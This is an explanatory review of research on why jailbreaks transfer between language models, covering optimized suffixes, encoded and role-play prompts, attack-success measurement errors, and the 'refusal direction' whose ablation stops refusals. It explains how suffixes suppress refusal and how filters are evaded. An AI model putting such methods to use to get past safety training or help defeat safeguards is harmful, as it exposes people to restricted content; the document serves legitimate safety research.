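# What jailbreaks that work across language models reveal about shared safety mechanisms

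## What jailbreak transfer is and how refusal is measured inside a model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks also work on models they weren't designed for, including models from competing companies, which researchers call transfer. This is somewhat surprising because the models can differ in size, architecture and training data. One possible reason is that they all refuse harmful requests through the same internal mechanism, so a prompt that disables it in one model disables it in the others. Transfer could also have more ordinary causes, and telling these explanations apart requires carefully defining what counts as a successful jailbreak and what it means to locate refusal among the numbers inside a model.

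### Safety training and refusal

A developer first trains a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the two main methods of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (the model learns to imitate example replies) and preference optimization (the model learns to favour replies that raters preferred). The developer also wraps every message in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Researchers usually look for refusal at these markers.

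Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse some requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "restricted behaviours" for whatever a developer trains a model to avoid, such as aiding a crime or leaking personal data. Models used to answer such requests usually with only a short apology, but this has changed somewhat. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, deployed with OpenAI's GPT-5, that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards safe help. A model trained this way often gives a partial answer or a redirection where an older one would have refused, so the absence of a refusal is poor evidence that a jailbreak worked on it.

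### Three kinds of jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt *P* that asks for restricted behaviour by submitting a modified prompt *P′*. Jailbreaks differ in how the attacker modifies *P*.

Human-crafted jailbreaks are readable prompts that a person wrote, for instance a role-play, a fictional frame or a persuasive rewording of the request.

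Encoded jailbreaks rewrite the request in a form that the model can decode but that looks nothing like ordinary harmful text, such as a cipher, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as plain characters), or letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that benchmarks usually also place the encoded text inside a template that announces the encoding and asks the model to work with it. An apparent effect of the encoding may therefore come from the template.

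An optimized suffix is a string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that an automated search finds and an attacker adds to the end of an otherwise unchanged request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search, which looks for the string that maximizes the probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues targeted the opening rather than a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, and because an agreeing opening can serve as the target for many requests. They expected that a model that began by agreeing would go on to answer, and in their experiments it often did. The search objective includes only the probability of certain output words, with no term for harm, refusal or anything inside the model. If optimized suffixes turn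 out to suppress a particular internal signal, that is therefore a discovery about the models rather than something built into the search.

### Transfer across requests and transfer across models

The source model is the one used to make or select a jailbreak, and the target model is the one the jailbreak is then tried on. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this a direct attack when the two models are the same and a transfer attack when they differ.

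Papers on jailbreaks often use "transfer" in two senses, which Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Intra-model transfer means that a suffix optimized for one request also works for other requests on the same model, while inter-model transfer means that it works on a different model. The researchers found that a suffix can fail on the request it was optimized for and still work on others. A jailbreak that works for many requests on one model is called universal, and "transfer" is best kept for success across models.

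A jailbreak can have one of these properties, universality or transfer, without the other. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes images that worked as universal jailbreaks against the models used to make them but mostly failed on other models, unless those were highly similar. Universality is evidence that one model may handle many harmful requests in the same way, which a single string can disrupt, but it doesn't show whether another model works that way too. Zou and colleagues combined the two properties from the start by optimizing a single suffix over many requests and several models at once, then testing it on further models.

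### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a jailbreak gets answered, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The rule for counting replies matters as much as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method was credited with a success if any of 392 sampled replies was harmful, while its rival got only one reply per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, harmful requests with no jailbreak. Sampling 50 replies per request at a high randomness setting and counting a success if any was harmful gave a rate of 0.83. A study that counted the best of many replies on the source model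 but only one reply on the target would therefore show a drop in success even if the two models were equally vulnerable.

The judges that decide whether a jailbreak succeeded also make errors. Early studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgment, partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so it complies but produces nothing useful. Newer judges still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on the same human-labelled replies. On one of the two datasets, their F1 scores (a measure that combines false alarms with missed successes) ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%.

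A judge that errs equally on every model would at least leave comparisons intact, but nothing guarantees that. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and each scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. A reader comparing those rates could wrongly conclude that the jailbreak transferred better to one model than to the other.

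A model may also refuse an encoded prompt because of the encoding, whether or not the request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful and harmless requests through the same encodings. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both. With mathematical bold letters, it refused 59% and 41%, so how much the gap shrinks depends on the encoding. Mistral-7B could not read the bold letters and refused everything written in them. If a cipher fails to transfer because the model refuses the format, we learn nothing from the failure about how that model handles harm.

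### The refusal direction

To study mechanisms rather than outputs, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes while producing a reply. A language model is a stack of layers. It keeps a vector for each token, often thousands of numbers long, and each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. This running sum is the residual stream. The symbol **x**ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(*t*) denotes its value at token position *i* and the start of layer *l* when the model processes prompt *t*.

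Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, look for refusal in this stream by plain subtraction. They average the activations over a set of harmful requests, average them again over a set of harmless ones, and take the difference:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

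They used 128 requests of each sort and computed one such vector for each combination of layer and chat-template token after the user's request. The refusal direction, **r**, is the candidate that did best in two tests on held-out requests while otherwise changing the model's behaviour least.

One of the tests is ablation. It removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction, at every layer and every token:

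$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x},$$

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length one. If the model then answers harmful requests, its refusals depended on that component. The other test is addition, **x**′ = **x** + **r**, applied at the layer from which the vector came. If the model then refuses harmless requests, the component is enough to cause refusal.

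In a made-up example with two dimensions instead of thousands, harmful requests have an average activation of (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference, (2, 0), so adding or ablating it changes only the first coordinate. Addition moves a harmless activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the harmful average. Ablation moves both (3, 1) and (1, 1) to (0, 1), so later layers can no longer use that axis to separate them.

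Arditi and colleagues reported both effects in 13 open chat models, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses the same subtraction, scaling the result to unit length. The method requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. It also does not establish that the vector represents refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and allow that the vector might stand for harm or danger, or for nothing with a simple name.

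Subtracting activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones can give different directions depending on the token at which the activations are read. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's request with the last template token after it. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. To test whether the two directions have different effects, they took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the model normally replies no. Pushing the activations along the direction from the earlier position tended to change the reply to yes. Pushing them along the direction from the later position still produced a no, as expected if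 that direction triggers refusal-like wording without changing the model's assessment of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, where the cosine between the two directions is 0.16 (1 would mean identical, 0 perpendicular). Ball and colleagues read their vector at the final token and describe it as capturing the model's representation of harmfulness, which is the wrong label for that position on Zhao and colleagues' evidence.

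### Three senses of a shared mechanism

"The models share a mechanism" can mean at least three things.

Two models share behaviour when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside them. For example, both might refuse to write a phishing email but explain how to bake bread. One might do this by computing something like harmfulness, and the other by reacting to a long list of suspicious words.

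Shared role means that each model has an internal component that does the same job, though the components may look different. For example, if ablating model A's refusal direction stops A from refusing, and ablating model B's own refusal direction stops B from refusing, the two directions have the same role, though the vectors can have different numbers of entries.

Shared geometry means that a component from one model has the same function in another after being carried across by a mapping fitted on unrelated data. For example, a researcher might fit a mapping from model A's activations to model B's using only cooking questions and news summaries, use it to carry A's refusal direction into B, and find that ablating the mapped direction stops B from refusing. The data need to be unrelated because a mapping fitted on refusals could create the match the researcher is testing for.

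*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small mathematical model in which two networks behave identically but can represent inputs differently. The first computes *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its internal representation of the input and *w* reads out the answer. The second uses the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the readout *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The two *Q*s cancel, so the outputs are identical and any change to the input affects both equally. But a change δ made directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ, which is generally different. If *Q* is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the strongest such change against the first network has on average a little over 1% of its original effect on the second, in either direction. The networks still share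 geometry in the sense above, because anyone who recovered *Q* could translate δ and restore its effect. So when a change copied directly from one network fails in another, that is only weak evidence that they don't share geometry.

### What transfer can be evidence for

Jailbreak prompts are changes to the input. In Gupta and colleagues' model they transfer with certainty for every choice of *Q*, so observing transfer there reveals nothing about whether the representations match. Real models are not exact functional copies of each other, but the point survives in a weaker form: transfer supports a shared mechanism only so far as transfer would be less likely without one. With *T* for the observed transfer and *M* for a shared mechanism in one stated sense,

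$$\frac{P(M \mid T)}{P(\text{not } M \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid M)}{P(T \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}.$$

In an example with invented figures, the odds that models share a refusal mechanism start out even, and a shared mechanism would produce the observed transfer 80% of the time. If models without a shared mechanism would produce that transfer 10% of the time, observing it raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to 89%. If they would produce it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 57%. The result depends almost entirely on how much transfer to expect from models that have no refusal mechanism in common.

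Four explanations are in play, and more than one can be true of the same jailbreak:

- Jailbreaks that transfer suppress a refusal mechanism that the models have in common, in the sense of shared role or shared geometry.
- Models represent text in general in similar ways, and jailbreaks exploit flaws in those representations, as Angell and colleagues propose.
- Models learned from overlapping data or from each other's outputs and so behave alike, which is what Zou and colleagues suspected when suffixes made on Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, worked best against OpenAI's models.
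- The prompts have surface features, such as forceful instructions or an unfamiliar format, to which any instruction-following model would respond, an idea that goes back to Wei and colleagues.

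## How often jailbreaks carry over from one model to another

Reported transfer rates range from zero to nearly 100%. Much of that spread reflects real differences between target models, and some comes from how each study counted successes. The most quoted figures date from 2023, when Zou and colleagues developed suffixes using small open models and found that they also worked on commercial chatbots.

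### The 2023 transfer rates

Zou and colleagues optimized three suffixes over the same 25 harmful requests. They used Vicuna 7B and 13B (7 and 13 billion parameters) as the source models for two of the suffixes, and added two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model, for the third. They also joined the three suffixes into one long one, then tested all four on 388 new requests against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered.

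| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with an instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Long joined suffix | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
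| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is the one that people usually quote, and it credits the attack with a request if any of the four suffixes worked. This rule matters a lot for PaLM-2, where the best single suffix got 36.1% and the four together got 66.0%. PaLM-2 also ran at a random setting, and the researchers accepted a success in any of eight replies, so the last row allows it up to 32 tries per request. (The running text of the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which is why second-hand accounts don't always match the table.)

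The suffixes still had an effect compared with the baselines. GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of the plain requests and 47.4% of those carrying the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix. The GPT and Claude models ran with randomness turned off, so sending the plain requests four times would have changed the baselines little.

The suffixes also tended to succeed on the same requests, at least on GPT-4. The table gives GPT-4 success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% for three separate suffixes. If their successes had been independent, at least one of the three would have worked on about 65% of the requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix included. Some requests were evidently easier to get answered than others, whichever suffix was used.

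Joining the suffixes into one longer suffix raised the best success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. Claude 2 answered only about eight of the 388 requests with any of the suffixes.

### Transfer during optimization

Zou and colleagues also tracked transfer during the search on the four source models. In the first half of the run, the suffix got better at making the source models agree, and it also succeeded more often on commercial models. In the second half, progress on the source models levelled off and transfer declined. The researchers suggest that the suffix may have overfit, becoming tuned to peculiarities of the source models that the commercial models didn't share.

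If that reading is right, their table may understate how well the method's suffixes can transfer. For each run they kept the suffix that scored best on the source models after 500 steps, which may not be the one that transferred best.

The decline may not be general, however. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) ran the same search on three large open models and tested the results on six small ones at many points during the search. For most pairs of models, the correlation between the number of steps and the transfer rate was near zero or slightly negative. The two studies don't directly conflict, because the targets in this one had only 125 million to about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the sources. But the rise and fall that Zou and colleagues saw comes from one run on one set of source models, so it is weak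 evidence by itself.

### Failed transfer to preference-optimized models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how far the 2023 result extends, using 13 open models, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They recreated three of the earlier sets of source models and made three suffixes on each. They used Llama-Guard, a model trained to flag harmful text, to classify the replies. They reported how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the same requests without a suffix, so requests that a model would have answered anyway didn't count. They also tested each suffix on the requests used to make it, which should be easier than the new requests that Zou and colleagues used.

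Transfer still varied between target models. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those made only on Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco 7B. The suffixes had no effect on average on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had used preference optimization to make these three models safer, but had not done so for MPT or Guanaco.

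OpenChat-3.5 is an exception, since it resisted the suffixes without preference optimization for safety. One possible reason is its system message, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In these experiments, OpenChat, Llama 2 and Starling shared a system message that included instructions to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco had one that only called for helpful and polite answers. The system message can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma had none and still resisted.

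Meade and colleagues then made suffixes on the resistant models themselves, and these didn't transfer consistently either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. But many of these suffixes hardly worked on the models they were made on, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks about whether effective suffixes transfer. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they raised the rate of harmful replies by an average of 4 percentage points. Of three suffixes made on the two Llama 2 models together, two got no harmful replies from either model.

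Zou and colleagues reported 84% success on new requests with a suffix made directly on Llama 2 7B Chat. Meade and colleagues used the same search on the same model and found low success that varied greatly between runs. They averaged over three runs, used a more varied set of requests, and judged success with Llama-Guard instead of a list of refusal phrases. They reproduced part of the earlier results, so these choices probably account for much of the gap.

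The paper also compares preference-optimized models with models that learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers made the most informative of these by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B on conversations that included replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. On five sets of plain harmful requests, this imitation gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time on average, against 0.0% for the model it imitated. Yet the search found effective suffixes for the imitation within its first few steps, while effective suffixes for the original were much harder to find. Two models can therefore refuse the same plain requests and still differ greatly in how easily a suffix gets past them.

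Suffixes from other models also transferred more to fine-tuned models than to preference-optimized ones. Meade and colleagues tried 21 sets of source models and kept the most successful set for each target. Even with the best set, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling showed almost no transfer, while two of the fine-tuned models, Koala and Saferpaca, showed a lot. Preference optimization may not explain the whole difference, because Meta also gave Llama 2 Chat far more safety training of every kind than the fine-tuned models got. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the amount of training.

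The resistant models also resisted direct attack, which matters for the question of shared mechanisms. A suffix from Vicuna might fail on Llama 2 because Llama 2 refuses by a different mechanism, or because it has the same mechanism in a form that is harder to disrupt. We can't tell which from transfer rates alone. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for such models, not that none exist.

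### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies cover more kinds of jailbreak and more recent models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) ran eight methods on 50 requests against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, a newer model from Alibaba. Some of these methods don't adapt the prompt to the target, so their results show how well the same kind of readable prompt works across model families. The table gives results for three of them, scored by a language model that checks for refusal and rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

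| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Fictional frame | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| Persuasive rewording, best of five | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| Request preceded by examples of harmful answers | 0% | 44% | 2% |

The fictional frame worked on all three models, though on Vicuna its success rate was only 8 percentage points higher than that of the plain requests. The examples of harmful answers worked on Vicuna but rarely on the other two. With 50 requests, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so only the large differences mean much.

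Success rates vary even more for public jailbreaks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested 73 prompts from places such as Reddit, Discord and GitHub on small open models. Of the runs that finished, 92% got past the model's refusals on Gemma 3 1B, 69% on Llama 3.2 3B, 17% on Llama 3.2 1B, 15% on Qwen3 1.7B and 2% on DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. The two Llama models belong to the same release, but the smaller one's rate is much closer to Qwen's than to the larger one's. A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good safety training, because 18 to 31 of the 73 runs timed out for each model, and a very small model may also fail to follow a long prompt.

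Maple, Yucel and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). They applied eleven known types of jailbreak to 264 requests on eight open models. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one. Role-play prompts and prompts that wrap the request in a fixed format were the most effective.

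That modest average combines different results for smaller and larger models. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average rise of about 21 percentage points. If the overall figure weights all eight models equally, the average change for the five larger ones was roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, judging errors, and training that leads a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. They also caution that eight models are too few for firm conclusions about size.

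Cai and colleagues studied transfer from large models to small ones and found that it depended heavily on how they made the prompts. Suffixes found with Zou and colleagues' search method transferred at rates of up to 0.88. Prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves candidates by recombining and mutating them, peaked at 0.53 and mostly stayed below 0.2. The topic also mattered. Prompts about violence from Llama 3 70B and Phi-3 transferred to the two most vulnerable small models at rates of 0.70 to 0.90, while similar prompts from Qwen1.5 72B often fell below 0.20 on the same targets.

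The 0.88 is hard to interpret, though. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts and didn't report how often the small models answered the harmful requests without a jailbreak. One of the two most vulnerable, OPT-125M, is a 2022 model that never had safety training. A prompt isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here if the model has no refusals to overcome. Their formula also counts only requests on which both the large and the small model gave an unsafe reply, so a method that did poorly on the large model would get a low transfer rate even if its prompts worked well on the small one.

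For closed models, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives rates on three Anthropic models. The strongest attack succeeded in 5.02% to 8.75% of attempts, but it revises its prompts based on the target's replies, so these rates don't measure transfer. Persuasive rewording with one try and no feedback is closer to a transfer test. It succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1, an 18-fold range across one company's models. The study calculates success per attempt instead of per request and requires four of five judges to agree, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones.

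Low rates for known jailbreaks also don't rule out more effective unpublished ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them developed by experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) against deployed safeguards. Earlier research had relied mainly on attacks from academic papers.

Any explanation of transfer has to account for mixed results. The same prompts often work unchanged on models from several developers, but they also fail on many others, sometimes including close relatives of the models they work on. Angell and colleagues, who tested 20 open models, also call transfer inconsistent and unpredictable.

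### What distorts the rates

A lenient judge can make a useless jailbreak appear to transfer almost perfectly. One method that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates the request into languages that are rare in training data. When they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, this method scored 92% on Llama 2, 100% on Vicuna and 96% on Qwen3. When they used a language model as the judge, it scored 2%, 6% and 0%. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they were harmless but contained no refusal phrase. In those cases, the three models shared a tendency to treat the prompt as a translation task.

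The choice of judge can also hide transfer. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, scored the fictional frame at 0% on all three models, while the language-model judge scored it at 30% to 50%. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) still calls checking for refusal phrases the standard approach, but adds a language-model judge as a second measure.

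Language-model judges also make errors. Maple and colleagues found that theirs tended to label safe replies as unsafe, which matters most when true success is rare. Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. The measured rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 5% × 98%, or 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the measured successes would be false alarms. Single-digit rates, such as those for recent closed models, are therefore hard to interpret without good evidence about how often the judge wrongly flags safe replies.

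Selecting the best-scoring jailbreaks can also bias estimates of transfer. Suppose twenty jailbreaks each have a true success rate of 10% on both a source model and a target model. A researcher tests all twenty on 50 requests against the source model and keeps the one with the highest score. If successes are independent, that score will average about 18.5% because of luck. The same jailbreak will average about 10% on the target, and the drop will look like a partial failure to transfer. If the researcher instead selects by score on the target, luck will make transfer look unusually good. Testing the chosen jailbreak again on new requests removes this bias in both cases.

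Repeated sampling also raises the baseline success rate of plain requests, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to the same model 100 times, their language-model judge rated at least one response a success for half of the requests, compared with none in their main test. A jailbreak that gets many tries should therefore be compared with a plain request that gets the same number.

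Angell and colleagues sampled ten replies to every prompt and computed both the average score and the highest, which can give quite different estimates of how well a jailbreak transfers. If a jailbreak works in 30% of replies on the source model and 7% on the target, its average success rate falls by about three-quarters. If it counts as successful when at least one of the ten replies succeeds, the rates become 97% and 52%, a drop of less than half.

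### Why closed products are weak evidence

Someone who sends a prompt to a commercial chatbot is testing a whole product. The developer may run a separate filter on the prompt before the model receives it and another on the reply before the user does. The measured success rate is then a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{prompt passes}) \times P(\text{model answers} \mid \text{prompt passes}) \times P(\text{reply passes} \mid \text{model answers}).$$

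In an invented example, a model would answer 60% of jailbroken requests, but its input filter lets only 20% of the requests through and its output filter blocks half of the harmful replies. The measured success rate is 6%, the same as for a product with no filters whose model answers 6% of the requests. An outsider who sees only this rate can't tell whether the model or the filters stopped the other attempts.

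Real filters can have effects of this size. Cai and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, which can examine the prompt alone, caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts made against Llama 3 70B. If it caught effective and ineffective prompts equally often, a jailbreak that worked on half of all requests without the filter would work on about 14% with it. Zou and colleagues suspected a similar effect with Claude, whose chat interface often returned nothing, apparently because of a content filter that the API didn't have.

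Successful jailbreaks of closed products are also ambiguous. If a product blocks a plain harmful request, the refusal may come from an input filter, and the model itself might have answered. A jailbreak that then succeeds may have evaded only the filter, so its success may not be evidence about how the model refuses.

Closed products also change without notice. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, where Zou and colleagues had reported up to 46.9%. OpenAI may have changed the model or its filters in between, or the new suffixes may have been worse, and outsiders cannot check. Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing and expected their published examples to stop working. With open models, researchers can test a fixed version without filters.

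## The case that transferable jailbreaks suppress the same refusal mechanism

Researchers can also examine what a jailbreak does inside an open model, and the results support a simple account of transfer. In this account, each safety-trained model computes a signal from the user's request and refuses only when that signal is strong. A jailbreak weakens the signal, and it transfers if the same text weakens the corresponding signal in another model.

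There is good evidence that refusal in many models depends on a simple signal, and reasonable evidence that successful suffixes lower it. One suffix lowering this signal in two different models would explain transfer, but there is much less evidence for that. Nearly all of this work concerns optimized suffixes, so the account may not cover every kind of jailbreak. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied a jailbreak that starts the model's reply with an agreeing phrase and found that no single direction gave clean control over refusal.

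### A refusal direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from four companies and five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. In each model, ablating a single direction stopped most refusals, and adding it caused refusals. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

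Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Llama 3 8B could still produce its standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat it, so the removal hadn't simply blocked those words.

Seven of the 13 models had gone through preference optimization, the kind of training that Meade and colleagues linked to poor transfer. The other six had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone. Both groups had a refusal direction, so the lack of one can't explain why some models resist suffixes. If the account is right, those models resist because the suffixes fail to suppress that direction.

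One possible reason separate companies end up with the same kind of mechanism is that models already learn from ordinary text to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety training attaches refusal to that distinction. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse. The base models' activations aligned with these directions on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, much as in the chat models.

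The best direction came from about a quarter of the way through the layers in Llama 2 70B but more than three-quarters of the way through in Qwen 72B. Neighbouring layers may work almost as well, so this isn't strong evidence of a real difference. On harmless requests, adding the direction made refusal almost certain in Llama 3 8B but only about as likely as not in Llama 3 70B.

### Refusals that survive without the direction

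The Llama 2 models are harder to explain this way. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from several models and tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own judge. The table compares the results with those for suffixes that other researchers optimized on several models at once.

| Model | Direction removed, no system message | Direction removed, default system message | Suffixes, default system message |
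|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% | 36.6% |

Even with the direction removed, Llama 2 70B almost never complied when given its default system message, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The wording of the message alone doesn't explain this, because the same message only lowered Qwen 7B's compliance rate from 79.2% to 75.5%. Llama 2 apparently has some way of refusing that doesn't depend on the direction, at least when a system message calls for caution. Meade and colleagues also ran Llama 2 with a safety-focused system message, so this second way of refusing could partly explain why their suffixes failed on it.

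On the two larger Llama 2 models, the suffixes succeeded more often than removing the direction did. With 159 requests, chance is unlikely to explain the gap on the 70B model. The suffixes must have done something besides cancelling the direction, or else pushed the activations along it past zero to the opposite sign. The method for extracting the direction may also have found only part of the signal. Arditi and colleagues describe it as heuristic and probably not optimal.

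Later work has tested the claim in other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that ablating a direction found with English requests raised Qwen2.5 14B's compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 99%, while adding it lowered compliance to 1%. But the effects varied a lot between languages, and the direction was less effective at causing refusal in languages that the model represents less like English. A single direction can therefore control refusal very well on the kind of text used to find it but less well on other text.

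### What one suffix does inside Qwen 1.8B

If refusal depends on a direction, a suffix that jailbreaks the model should reduce its activation along that direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this in Qwen 1.8B. They generated 100 suffixes and chose one that worked on many requests. They then ran 128 harmful requests that the model refused, each once alone, once with the chosen suffix, and once with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix served as a control because adding any 20 tokens might change the activations.

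At the last token before the reply, the activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when a harmful request appeared alone or with a random suffix. With the jailbreak suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the drop. They measured how much each attention head's output added to the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that added most. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to a later one. It has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the earlier tokens, so more attention to some means less to others. The eight heads normally attended to the request, which contains the harmful content. With the chosen suffix in place, they attended mostly to the suffix and added much less to the refusal direction.

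A plausible explanation is that the suffix draws attention away from the request, so the heads pick up less of the harmful content, the refusal signal stays low, and the model answers. The ablation results support the last step, since they show that removing the signal is enough to stop this model from refusing.

These results don't show that the suffix works only by lowering the refusal signal. To test that, researchers would need to restore the signal while leaving the suffix in place, then see whether refusals came back.

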